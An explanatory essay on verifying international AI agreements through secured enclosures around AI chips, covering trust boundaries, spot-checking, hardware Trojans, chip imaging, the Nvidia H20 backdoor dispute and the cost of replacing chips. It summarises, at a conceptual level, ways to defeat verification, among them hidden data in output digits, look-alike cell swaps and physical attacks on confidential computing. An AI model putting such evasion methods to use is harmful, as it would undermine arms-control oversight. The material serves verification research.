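# Enclosure-based verification for older AI chips and for chips too complex to inspect

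## What an enclosure verifies, and why old and complex chips need one

Enclosure-based verification is a proposed way to check whether a state is keeping to an international agreement on AI. Typically, two states have agreed to limit AI training, and one must show the other what its data centre computes. Engineers put a secured physical boundary around the AI chips, the data-centre processors that firms such as Nvidia and Huawei design for training and running large models. The boundary can be as small as a server case or as large as a building, and equipment simpler than the chips records what goes in and out. The natural alternative is to build the check into the chips themselves, which an enclosure makes unnecessary.

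*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the state that has to show its compliance the Prover and the state that checks it the Verifier, terms taken from computer security. A company can also be a Prover, and an international body can be a Verifier. Under a mutual limit, each state would be both Prover and Verifier.

The Verifier cannot tell from a distance whether a data centre is following the rules. Satellite images show its rough size, and other sources may reveal the type of hardware in it. But *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, July 2025) points out that the same chips can train a forbidden model or run a permitted one, and nothing visible from outside reliably distinguishes the two. Inspectors could find out if the Prover let them read everything, but that would expose its models, code and data,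 which are among its most valuable secrets. Similarly, the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, partly because effective inspection might have exposed the trade secrets of civilian biotechnology firms.

### Evidence from the chip and evidence from around it

An on-chip mechanism is a verification function built into the AI chip. The most developed example is confidential computing, a set of chip features that hide data from the machine's operator and attest which code is running. It lets a Verifier confirm that an agreed test ran on the Prover's model without either side seeing the other's material. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. On-chip mechanisms depend on a root of trust, usually a secret key stored in the hardware. The device signs its reports with this key, so anyone who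 copies it can sign false reports.

Off-chip mechanisms sit in separate equipment, such as a network tap that records or samples the data passing between machines, or a meter that measures the chips' power draw. A tap alone would reveal the Prover's secrets to the Verifier, so most designs combine it with cryptographic commitments. A commitment is a short string that is computed from a piece of data but does not reveal it. The Verifier gets this string while the Prover keeps the data. If the Prover later produces altered data, the string computed from it will not match the one the Verifier holds.

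The Verifier needs to check only a random sample of the records. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and the Verifier checks *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) calculates that 3,200 checks would expose misreporting of one record in a thousand with 96 per cent probability, however much traffic the data centre handles.

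### Two different problems with relying on the chip

Legacy hardware lacks functions that a verification scheme needs. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations offer confidential computing, but many older AI chips do not, and nobody can add a circuit to a finished chip. New firmware (the low-level code that runs a device) can add some functions later, but *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) notes that it still relies on whatever limited security the hardware already has.

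A complex chip, by contrast, may well have the function, but nobody can establish that it works as claimed or that the chip contains nothing else. Nvidia did not design Hopper's version to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, and a Prover that owns the building has ample opportunity to carry them out. Comparable features in other processors have also proved vulnerable. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. They also describe how a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module in 2020, despite its high security certification.

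Those were accidents, but a designer or manufacturer could also plant a flaw on purpose. No known method can image the tens of billions of transistors in a leading-node chip (one made with the newest, smallest-feature process) without destroying it. Checks during design and manufacture cannot rule out a planted flaw either. According to Cankaya and colleagues, a 2026 survey by Ilhan and others concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

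Replacing old chips with new ones supplies the missing function, but it also fills the data centre with the chips that are hardest to examine, so it helps to treat the two problems separately.

### Moving the trust boundary

Enclosure-based verification rests on the claim, made by Harack and colleagues, that moving the trust boundary lets verification work both on older hardware and on chips too complex to inspect after manufacture. They credit the idea to a 2024 report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a design in which a small, auditable "guarantee processor" monitors the AI chip.

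A trust boundary separates the components that a guarantee relies on from those that can misbehave without breaking it. It need not follow the walls of the enclosure. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which the AI chip and the guarantee processor share one sealed case, and the processor sits between the chip and the outside world. If the check uses only what the guarantee processor can observe for itself, the AI chip is outside the trust boundary even though it is inside the enclosure.

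Suppose a sealed server has one data cable, with a tap on it. The tap computes a commitment for each batch of data and sends it to the Verifier, while the Prover stores the data. Some weeks later, the Verifier picks a batch. The Prover brings the stored data and a declaration of what the server was doing to a facility that both sides have secured. Computers there confirm that the data match the commitment, then run the declared computation again to see whether the results agree, a step called re-execution. If the Prover declared that a certain model answered certain questions, running that model on the same questions should produce the recorded answers, or something very close to them.

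The Verifier never relies on a report from the AI chip, so the comparison is still informative even though the chip may have no security features, broken ones, or circuits its buyer knows nothing about. The same arrangement can therefore work for a chip that lacks the function and for one whose function nobody can confirm.

The enclosure reduces the number of possible chip faults that can spoil the check, but it does not make the chip itself trustworthy, because any hidden function is still there.

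### Four conditions

The argument holds only under four conditions, each harder to meet than it sounds: the two sides know every channel that crosses the boundary, the boundary is intact, the monitoring equipment is trustworthy, and the records reveal enough about the computation.

Network cables are easy to find, but hardware can also signal by radio, through the power line, by sound or by heat. As transmitters shrink, it becomes harder to show that a building contains none. Cankaya and colleagues state that their design, which commits to all traffic entering and leaving a data centre, depends on their gateway being the only way out, and they leave the physical monitoring to others. Harack and colleagues presume that inspectors have already verified the hardware inside the perimeter and found it incapable of other communication. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the promise to handle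 chips that nobody can inspect. For such chips, the enclosure itself probably has to prevent communication, for instance with shielding that blocks radio waves whatever the chip contains.

The strength the boundary needs depends on what the Prover is promising. Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure, which shows detectable signs of interference, sufficient for checking past use, because nobody could break into a large number of them unnoticed. For a promise about future use, the enclosure must also disable the chips when someone forces it open. Otherwise, a Prover that no longer cares about detection can open the enclosures and keep using the chips. Both kinds of enclosure are very difficult to build against a state that is willing to spend years on the attack.

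The approach gains most from its monitoring equipment. Moving the trust boundary helps only if the components left inside it are easier to trust than an AI chip, as a tap or gateway plausibly is. Such a device has one narrow task, and manufacturers can often build it from trailing-node chips, whose older process and larger features make inspection or joint production more realistic. It is still unclear whether such equipment can keep up with the traffic of a modern data centre.

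Re-execution is harder to simplify, because repeating an AI computation at a tolerable speed takes AI chips. Harack and colleagues would do it in a neutral data centre, using confidential computing. This still relies on chips that nobody can fully inspect, but they would be in a facility that both sides guard, which is a much better place for them than the Prover's own premises.

Harack and colleagues warn that a Verifier who inspects all the data passing in and out of a data centre still will not know its full meaning. A Prover might hide information in the last digits of numbers, where it looks like noise, or spend weeks on undeclared work whose result is short enough to hide in almost any data leaving the site. Cankaya and colleagues accept this limit for their own design, which obstructs the export of results but does not directly prevent hidden computation. The design does not fully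 block export either. They estimate that the small variations left in a model's ordinary outputs could carry large files out of a big cluster unless re-execution becomes nearly exact.

A smaller enclosure helps somewhat, because a boundary around each server exposes traffic that never crosses a boundary around the building. Baker and colleagues propose supplementing the enclosure by measuring the power the chips draw and checking whether the declared work accounts for it, because a long hidden computation uses electricity even if its output is a single word.

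### Chips that nobody declared

Enclosures apply only to chips that the Verifier knows about and do not reveal chips that the Prover never enclosed. Baker and colleagues therefore separate accounting for all work in known data centres from showing that no hidden clusters exist. A verification regime is roughly as strong as the weaker of the two.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that the search for hidden chips will fail before the monitoring of known facilities does. As AI methods improve, a dangerous computation needs fewer chips, so a hidden facility can be smaller and harder to tell from an ordinary building. This has little effect on monitoring at known facilities, where each chip is already watched. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect facilities down to about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 chips of the Nvidia H100 class, but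 may miss smaller ones.

They also draw on counts by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China, and the other 3.36 million belong to smaller firms or to owners it could not identify. Identifying a chip's owner does not show where the chip is, and Epoch AI had located the facilities for only 15 per cent of the chips. However, it looked only for large sites and used public sources.

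How much the gap matters depends on the rule. In discussing chip use, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) assumes that the vast majority of AI chips are already monitored. For some rules, even that is not enough. Running a finished model takes relatively few chips, so a check on that activity gives high confidence only if it covers virtually all the relevant clusters. Enclosures help indirectly because the stock of chips is finite, so the more of it the Prover can account for, the less remains for undeclared work. This accounting is reliable only if nobody is making chips in secret.

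Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about known facilities, provided that either the agreement excludes chips without built-in security or off-chip methods cover those chips. They consider it an open question whether off-chip methods can cover every case.

### What each side fears from the same chip

A backdoor is a hidden function that gives someone unauthorised access or control. It threatens the Prover and the Verifier in different ways, depending largely on who installed it.

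The Verifier fears hidden computation. If the Prover's own industry made the chips, a backdoor might let the operator run undeclared work while the chip's security features sign a report that shows none of it. An enclosure addresses this risk fairly directly, because the Verifier no longer uses the report.

The Prover worries about espionage and sabotage, above all when the chips come from the Verifier's country or one of its allies. A backdoor might copy a secret model to a foreign intelligence service or shut the chips down in a crisis. The enclosure helps somewhat against espionage, because a wall that stops the Prover from sending out unrecorded results also hinders a covert transmitter. It does very little against sabotage, because a chip could be built to fail on a certain date without any outside signal. The monitoring equipment adds another risk, since its taps and sensors could also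 contain hidden functions. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides vet a simple common design, scan the finished devices and physically limit what the devices can transmit.

Petrie and Aarne's list of requirements has one entry ruling out backdoors for secret surveillance or control, and another ruling out deliberate flaws that would let insiders bypass the guarantees.

The fears also differ in how many altered chips it would take for them to come true. If a Prover has to alter a large share of its chips to hide a forbidden training run, inspectors who examine a random sample have a fair chance of catching it. Spying may take only one altered chip. Harack and colleagues give the example of a single altered device that lets an outsider into a pod, a group of dozens to hundreds of AI chips working as one unit, where large amounts of sensitive data are unencrypted. Inspecting a sample cannot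 rule that out, because there is no known way to prove that two chips are identical. An enclosure therefore reduces the Verifier's need to trust the chip more than the Prover's, because the Prover still has to process its secrets on it.

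## Can a finished AI chip be inspected? The Nvidia H20 dispute and chip-imaging experiments

On 31 July 2025, the Chinese government publicly raised the concern that someone other than its owner might control an imported AI chip. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor security risks" in the H20 and provide supporting documents. Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with US export restrictions. TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025) gives the regulator's reasons in English. The regulator claimed that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking, locating and remotely shutting down its chips was mature. It also cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips.

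The lawmakers' proposal was the Chip Security Act, which two members of the House of Representatives had introduced in May, as Tang (2025) reported for the Associated Press in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*. The bill would require high-end chips to carry mechanisms that detect smuggling or exploitation, but it had not moved through Congress by the time of the summons. The US government had blocked H20 sales to China in April and lifted the block about two weeks before the regulator acted.

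Nvidia immediately denied the charge, telling the Associated Press that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. On 5 August, its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that Nvidia's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Reber argued that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit. He cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers soon found serious weaknesses. This is a decent argument that Nvidia would be foolish to build a backdoor, but it doesn't give a suspicious government a way to check whether the chips contain one.

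A summons is typically not a penalty under Chinese law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), and the regulator does not appear to have published a technical finding for or against the H20 since. The trade dispute has moved on to a more powerful chip, the H200, which President Trump cleared for sale to China in December 2025. China restricted imports of it the following month. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) lists security concerns among the possible motives, alongside support for domestic chipmakers and bargaining with Washington. Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that the US government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. But in November 2026 Nvidia was selling only small amounts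 of H200s there, partly because Beijing was slow to approve purchases, according to The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026). Those chips travel from Taiwan to China through the United States so that Washington can collect a 25 per cent tariff, and a buyer might worry about tampering along the way.

China had thousands of H20s that its engineers could take apart, but whether this could have settled the matter depends on where the backdoor would be. Firmware can track or disable a chip without any dedicated circuit, and a new version can arrive after the inspection. A hidden circuit that Nvidia designed into the H20 would be in every chip, while one added by tampering during manufacture or shipping might be in only a few.

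### Taking a chip apart

A chip's transistors lie in the silicon at the bottom. Above them are layers of metal wiring, which small vertical plugs called vias connect to each other and to the transistors. To see everything, analysts have to remove the layers one at a time, a process called delayering:

1. They open the package and polish or etch the surface until one layer is exposed.
2. They photograph that layer with a scanning electron microscope, which takes thousands of small images, and software stitches the images into a map.
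3. They remove the layer and photograph the one beneath it, repeating this until they reach the transistors.
4. They line up the maps, trace the wires and vias from layer to layer, and work out which components connect to which. The result is a netlist, a full list of components and connections.
5. They compare the result with the design that the maker claims to have used.

The industry already does this to investigate failures and to gather evidence in patent disputes. But Baker and colleagues note that modern chips can have up to 100 layers, with features a few nanometres across (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). Some layers are also much harder to image than others. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) cites an estimate that a good image of the contact layer, where the wiring meets the transistors, costs 16 times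 as much as an image of a metal layer.

A saboteur can also alter a chip without changing the shape of any component. Manufacturers add impurities called dopants to the silicon to set how each transistor behaves, and changing the dopants can make a transistor fail or give a fixed output while its outline stays the same. Advanced microscopy can detect such changes in theory, but according to the 2015 paper, this is extremely difficult for large, modern designs.

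Electrical tests don't destroy the chip as delayering does, but they catch much less. Testers can measure a chip's power draw or electromagnetic emissions and look for traces of extra circuitry. According to the same paper, this typically works only if the addition is no more than 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the whole design. On a chip with 50 billion transistors, an addition of fewer than about 5 million could therefore escape notice. Testers can also run the chip and check its answers, but a backdoor that needs a rare trigger probably won't activate during the tests.

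### Matching the design and trusting the design

If Nvidia had given the Chinese regulator the H20's complete design files, and Chinese analysts had found that every chip they took apart matched them exactly, this would be good evidence that no factory or shipper had altered those chips. It would not show whether Nvidia's designers had put in a backdoor, because the backdoor would appear in both the files and the chips.

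Baker and colleagues therefore treat the two checks separately. The first compares the manufactured chip with its claimed layout, the geometric plan of every shape on every layer. The second determines whether the design behind the layout is free of backdoors, which requires understanding the circuit.

Engineers describe a chip's behaviour in a hardware description language, and software turns that description into a netlist and then into a layout. A Verifier who has studied the description still needs to know that the layout came from it. The Verifier could run the software again and compare the layouts, but the software may not produce the same layout twice, and a modern design job can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. The alternative is to work backwards from the layout to the circuit, as in the fourth step of delayering.

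Somebody then has to check the design itself. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a circuit does what its specification requires, is the most rigorous method available, but it takes a lot of labour and is hard to apply to complex hardware, though better automated provers should help. The designer would also have to disclose some of its most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that the loss may be smaller than it looks, since thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading chip designs, though I doubt this would reassure Nvidia much.

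Even if a chip perfectly matches a clean design, its manufacturer could have kept a copy of its secret key. A microscope would not reveal this, because keeping a copy doesn't require changing any transistors.

### A blind test with forty planted changes

The best public experiment on matching chips to designs is reported in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023). Puschner, Moos and colleagues checked four real chips for hardware Trojans, which are malicious changes to a chip's circuit. The chips came from successive manufacturing generations, which the industry labels 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres.

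Nobody can add a Trojan to a finished chip, so Thorben Moos, who had designed the chips during his doctorate, altered the design files instead, making ten changes for each chip. His colleagues then searched for differences between the files and the chips without knowing what he had changed or where. He changed standard cells, the small ready-made blocks from which designers assemble a digital circuit. Each cell performs a simple operation, such as combining two signals or storing one bit. Four of the ten changes imitated adding a cell where the design had only inactive filler, and six imitated replacing one working cell with another.

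The searchers needed to photograph only the lowest layer of each chip, which contains the cells, so they milled and etched away the silicon from the back to reach it. Software aligned the photographs with the design file, cropped out the image of each cell and compared it with another cell of the same type. It also checked for vias in places that should have held only filler.

| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
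|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells on the chip | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined (mm²) | 2.089 | 1.848 | 1.052 | 0.962 |
| Microscope time (hours) | about 34 | about 23 | about 53 | about 36 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |

Overall, the team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, few enough for a person to check every flagged cell in a reasonable time. Debris or dust had caused 161 of the false alarms. All three missed changes were replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. In Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, the researchers were cautiously optimistic and hoped that better microscopes, a clean room and machine learning would let them find the rest.

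Three years later, a group that included several of the original researchers tested that hope on the same images. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) examined whether the misses came from poor photographs or from the cells themselves. For each type of cell, they aligned 50 photographs and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them, which removed nearly all the noise. They then compared every pair of cell types that had the same width but different functions, scoring each pair from 0 (no vias in common) to 1 (identical).

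On the 28-nanometre chip, five pairs of cells scored 1. The 90- and 40-nanometre chips had one such pair each, and the closest pair on the 65-nanometre chip scored 0.97. Most of the matching cells are logical opposites. For example, an inverter flips a signal, while a buffer passes it on unchanged. Some inverters and buffers on the 28-nanometre chip have exactly the same pattern of vias, so a sharper photograph of the same kind would not distinguish them.

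Dorschel and colleagues showed what an attacker could do with this by altering the design of Ibex, a small open-source processor. Swapping two cells in the 28-nanometre version made the processor give every program the highest privileges, including access to secret keys in protected memory. They did not manufacture the altered chip, and the change is crude enough that someone would notice it once an ordinary program reached protected data. A subtler Trojan would need a trigger and more cells.

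Their method also found all 24 of the replaced cells in the original experiment, including the three that the first team missed. False alarms fell from 343 to 91 on the 28-nanometre chip but rose from 6 to more than 5,000 on the 65-nanometre one, where bright spots in the images looked like vias. I would not read much into the perfect score, because Moos made his replacements at random places, whereas a capable attacker would pick pairs of cells that look alike.

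Designers can block this particular attack by leaving out the nine problematic cell types. Doing so increased the 28-nanometre design's area by 0.013 per cent and its power use by 0.022 per cent. An attacker could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would no longer resemble anything that belonged in the design. The remedy is useful for simple monitoring chips that both sides intend to check, but it cannot be applied to a chip that already exists.

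Both studies also assume an honest design and leave out most of what a hostile state could do in a factory. Neither examined the metal wiring, so both would have missed a rerouted wire. AI chips are also much larger and have finer features than anything in the experiment. StatNano's *New X-Ray World Record* puts current manufacturing at more than 100 million transistors per square millimetre. At 100 million per square millimetre, a chip with 50 billion transistors covers about 500 square millimetres. At the speed of the 28-nanometre experiment, one microscope would take just over two years to photograph a single layer, and finer features would slow the job further.

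### Looking inside with X-rays

X-rays can pass through a chip, so in principle they could show its interior without delayering. The most promising technique is ptychography. A narrow X-ray beam scans the sample in small, overlapping steps, and a detector records how the sample scatters the beam at each step. Because the steps overlap, a computer can work out the one image that fits all the patterns, without a lens. Repeating this from many angles gives a three-dimensional map.

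Until recently, the method could resolve details down to about 15 nanometres, too coarse for the smallest transistors. In 2024, Tomas Aidukas and colleagues at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland reported in *Nature* that they had reached 4 nanometres on a commercial chip of the 7-nanometre generation. According to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024), they replaced each long exposure with a burst of short ones, which revealed that a slight wobble of the beam was causing most of the blur and allowed them to correct for it.

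The team collected data for the image for 40 hours. They recorded about 14,000 resolution elements per second, or about 2 billion in total, each 4 nanometres across. Together these elements fill roughly 130 cubic micrometres, the volume of a cube with sides of about 5 micrometres, which is less than a tenth of the width of a human hair.

Covering a 500-square-millimetre chip would take about 20 million such cubes, side by side. At 40 hours per cube, a single instrument would need around 90,000 years. The institute's X-ray source, a particle accelerator called the Swiss Light Source, was due for an upgrade that could in theory cut the 40 hours to one, but the whole chip would still take more than 2,000 years. These figures are rough and assume that one cube is deep enough to include all the wiring, but no plausible correction would make the inspection practical.

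Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography*, state that such imaging methods lack the throughput for large-scale chip inspection. They propose scanning strategies that exploit the regular, layered structure of chips to collect less data. This would also lower the radiation dose, which matters because X-rays can damage a chip and its owner needs it to work after the inspection.

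X-rays may become useful sooner for checking a small, known part of a chip, or for rechecking a spot that another test has flagged. If scanning becomes thousands of times faster, the case for enclosures will weaken somewhat, although an image alone would not show whether the design contained hidden functions.

### How many chips would inspectors have to destroy?

A thorough inspection ruins the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample. The chance that the sample includes at least one altered chip is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the fraction of chips altered and *k* is the number examined. This is the same formula used for spot-checking records.

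If 1 per cent of the chips in a 100,000-chip data centre have a hidden function, inspectors who destroy 300 chips at random will find at least one altered chip with a probability of 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. They lose 0.3 per cent of the stock, which is expensive but conceivable. This example applies to a Prover hiding a forbidden training run. A big run would need more than the 1,000 altered chips assumed here, which would make it easier to catch.

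If only one of the 100,000 chips is altered, destroying 100 gives inspectors a 0.1 per cent chance of finding it. To reach 95 per cent, they would have to destroy 95,000 chips, leaving only 5,000 for the data centre. Inspectors would face this problem with a spy who needs only one way into a pod, or with someone who intercepts a single shipment.

The charge against the H20 fits neither case well. If Nvidia had built tracking or remote shutdown into the design, every chip would have it, so inspectors would need to examine only one. But they would struggle to recognise the function among billions of transistors without a trustworthy description of what each one was for.

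The arithmetic also assumes that an inspector who examines an altered chip will notice the alteration. If inspectors overlook half of the altered chips they examine, the chance of success in the 1 per cent case falls from 95 to 78 per cent. Examining more chips makes up for this if the misses are due to bad luck, such as dust on the sample. But if the attacker has swapped two cells that look identical, inspectors will miss the change every time, however many chips they destroy.

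### Speeding up the search or narrowing it

Baker and colleagues are less pessimistic about delayering than these numbers might suggest, because a state could divide the work. It could take a separate copy of the chip for each layer, remove material down to a different depth in each copy, and photograph all the layers at the same time. It could also process several sampled chips together, and divide the imaging of each layer by slicing the chip or using many electron beams at once. Machines that make the patterned masks for chip production already use up to 260,000 beams, but nobody has shown that one could be converted into an inspection microscope.

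This could cut the time per layer from two years to weeks, but it would require far more equipment and destroy far more chips. Photographing each layer on a separate copy would take at least 50 copies for a chip with 50 layers, and the combined picture would describe a real chip only if all the copies were identical. Inspectors can reasonably assume this when they want to learn what Nvidia designed. The assumption is much less reasonable when they suspect that someone altered a few chips, because they would see only one layer of each copy and could easily miss a change in another.

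A cheaper option is to examine only the part of the chip that the Verifier relies on, such as the security module that holds the secret key and signs reports. This part is much smaller than the whole chip, and its maker might be willing to disclose its design. Inspectors may also need to examine the memory that holds the chip's first start-up code, because malicious start-up code can hide from software checks.

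But the inspectors would have to confirm that the chip uses the block. Baker and colleagues warn that it could be a decoy, with the real decisions made elsewhere on the chip. Tracing the block's connections through the rest of the chip would bring back some of the work the shortcut was meant to save. A sound security module also does little to reassure a Prover who fears sabotage, because a circuit that shuts the chip down could be anywhere on it.

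### Watching the chips being made

If inspecting a finished chip reveals too little, inspectors could watch the factory instead. They would check that it received the agreed design, that nobody changed the files or the masks, and that the chips leaving the production line were the ones they had watched being made. Dorschel and colleagues recommend a modest version for any sensitive chip, with authenticated design files, strict access controls and a traceable log of changes. Those measures are cheap and would stop an outsider or a single dishonest employee, but not a government that controlled the factory and its logs. A treaty would therefore need inspectors from the other side.

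For leading-node chips, this could expose trade secrets. Harack and colleagues point out that firms such as Nvidia and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that dominates advanced chip production, owe part of their lead to knowledge that inspectors might pick up. The firms' governments would treat the loss of that knowledge as an economic threat and perhaps a military one. For Nvidia's chips, the arrangement would probably mean admitting Chinese inspectors to factories in Taiwan, which is hard to imagine at present.

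There may be ways around this. Harack and colleagues note that if somebody developed a method of joint oversight that protected the secrets, states could build verification functions directly into the fastest chips, which would be much more efficient than surrounding them with other equipment. No such method exists yet. Baker and colleagues also mention trusted foundries, which are factories that the Verifier already has reason to trust. The US Department of Defense runs such a programme for its own chips, but Beijing would suspect a foundry that Washington trusts.

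Factory inspectors also face the problem that troubled the H20's buyers, which is that the design itself may contain a backdoor. They can confirm that the factory followed the design, but a factory that follows the design will also build any backdoor in it. Cooperative manufacture therefore has to include cooperative design, or at least a design that both sides can read. This cooperation would have to begin years before the chips were needed, and it can't help verify the millions of AI chips already in use.

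## AI chips already installed: replace, exempt or retrofit

An agreement signed tomorrow would apply first to chips already running. The parties could replace those chips with new ones built for verification, exempt them from monitoring, or retrofit them with separate monitoring equipment. The choice depends largely on how much computing power the older chips provide and how fast their share of the total is shrinking as newer chips are added.

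### How much of the stock is old

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates sales from company accounts, reported prices and analysts' figures. Because chips differ greatly in speed, it converts them into H100-equivalents by comparing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations with that of Nvidia's H100. An A100, from the Ampere generation that Nvidia launched in 2020, counts as about 0.3 of an H100, and a Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5.

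Epoch AI's chip-by-chip figures stop in October 2025, so a 2026 estimate requires some extrapolation. They show 12.6 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of June 2025. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total capacity then grew 2.6-fold in a year, which gives about 33 million by mid-2026. Blackwell supplied half of that, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an account of the same analysis on the Russian technology site iXBT. Sales of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, had almost stopped by late 2025, so its total has probably changed little since. The figure for other makers is the total minus Nvidia's three generations, and it is the least certain in the table.

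| Generation | Sold by October 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | Mid-2026 estimate (million) | Share in mid-2026 | Confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Ampere | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1% | No |
| Nvidia Hopper | 4.6 | about 4.7 | 14% | Yes |
| Nvidia Blackwell | 6.4 | about 16.5 | 50% | Yes |
| Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | 6.7 | about 11.5 | 35% | Varies |
| Total | 18.1 | about 33 | | |

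The table counts chips sold, some of which still lack a building or a power supply. Epoch AI put cumulative sales at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and guessed that about 16 million were operating. The table also leaves out A100s sold before 2022 and doesn't account for chips that owners have scrapped. If growth has continued at the same rate, the total is close to 50 million in early December 2026, and the shares of Ampere and Hopper are even smaller.

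Nvidia's confidential computing began with its Hopper chips, so roughly two thirds of the mid-2026 stock of AI chips supports it. That share may fall because shipments of Google's TPU chips are growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second.

Epoch AI's figures include about 1.1 million H100-equivalents of chips made for the Chinese market up to late 2025, and Huawei made about two thirds of that. A scheme that relied on Nvidia's security features would therefore cover much less of what a Chinese Prover owns than of what an American one does. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a much larger total of 2.7 to 2.8 million, but that includes smuggled chips and computing that Chinese firms rent from Western clouds.

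### Confidential computing on a machine the Prover holds

Chipmakers developed confidential computing mainly for cloud customers, such as a bank that rents a server. The cloud company has little reason to attack its own servers with laboratory equipment, and it would lose its customers if anyone found out.

A Prover has a motive to tamper with its chips, and it can keep a server on a workbench for months. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expected that confidential computing would soon help states check each other's models, but warned that existing AI chips might not be secure enough against a well-resourced state.

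In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks that bore this out. All three require physical access to the server, and they affect the main processor that works alongside the AI chips:

- Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, affected Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the two companies' confidential computing features, on servers with an older type of memory. It exposed protected data. On AMD machines it also undermined the assurance that the approved software was running.
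- WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, affected SGX on similar servers. The researchers obtained the key that signs the machine's reports and could forge them.
- TEE.fail, from a group that overlapped with the WireTap team, extended the problem to newer servers and to TDX, Intel's more recent feature, as well as SGX and SEV-SNP.

TEE.fail matters most here because it also undermined remote checks of Nvidia's AI chips. Those checks rely partly on the processor beside the chip, and the researchers could use that processor's key to make unprotected AI work appear protected.

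Intel and AMD responded that their products are not meant to withstand such physical attacks, and AMD said it had no plans to issue a fix for TEE.fail. This is defensible for a cloud product, because buyers can choose a company that guards its buildings. Under a treaty, someone other than the Prover would have to guard the machine, or it would have to be kept in a tamper-detecting enclosure. Hopper and Blackwell chips may therefore need an enclosure almost as much as Ampere chips do, though their security features would still be useful inside one.

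### Replacing the old chips

RAND, the research institute where Baker works, has illustrated the cost of replacement with 4 million H100s at $30,000 each, or $120 billion. The price now looks a little high, because Epoch AI's *Methodology* cites Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that Nvidia had earned $100 billion from 4 million Hopper chips sold outside China, or $25,000 each. The number of chips looks low, since Epoch AI counts 4.3 million H100s and H200s plus about 1.6 million Hopper variants that Nvidia made for China.

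In practice, an owner would want to replace the computing power, and newer chips provide more of it per dollar. Ampere and Hopper chips together amount to about 5 million H100-equivalents. Just under 2 million B300 chips, the later version of Blackwell, would match that and cost about $84 billion at Epoch AI's price of $43,000 each. Chips also need servers, cables and cooling. At the $51,000 to $55,000 per chip that Apple reportedly paid for complete racks, the total would be between $100 billion and $108 billion. RAND's figure still holds up well because the larger stock and cheaper computing roughly cancel out.

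Nvidia's data-centre business earned $89 billion in a single quarter of 2026, according to ITPro's *‘Now, compute is revenue’*, so the industry could afford the sum. Supply is the tighter limit. Huang says demand already exceeds what Nvidia can deliver, so each replacement chip would leave one fewer for expansion.

Ampere is much easier to replace. One B300 does the work of about eight A100s, so it can replace a typical A100 server. Replacing the whole generation would cost around $7 billion, including servers, and would remove the Nvidia chips that have no confidential computing at all.

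Replacement would cost far more if the parties decided that no chip now on sale is trustworthy enough. Replacing all 33 million H100-equivalents at Blackwell prices would cost about $560 billion, excluding servers, and could not begin until a better chip had been designed and manufactured.

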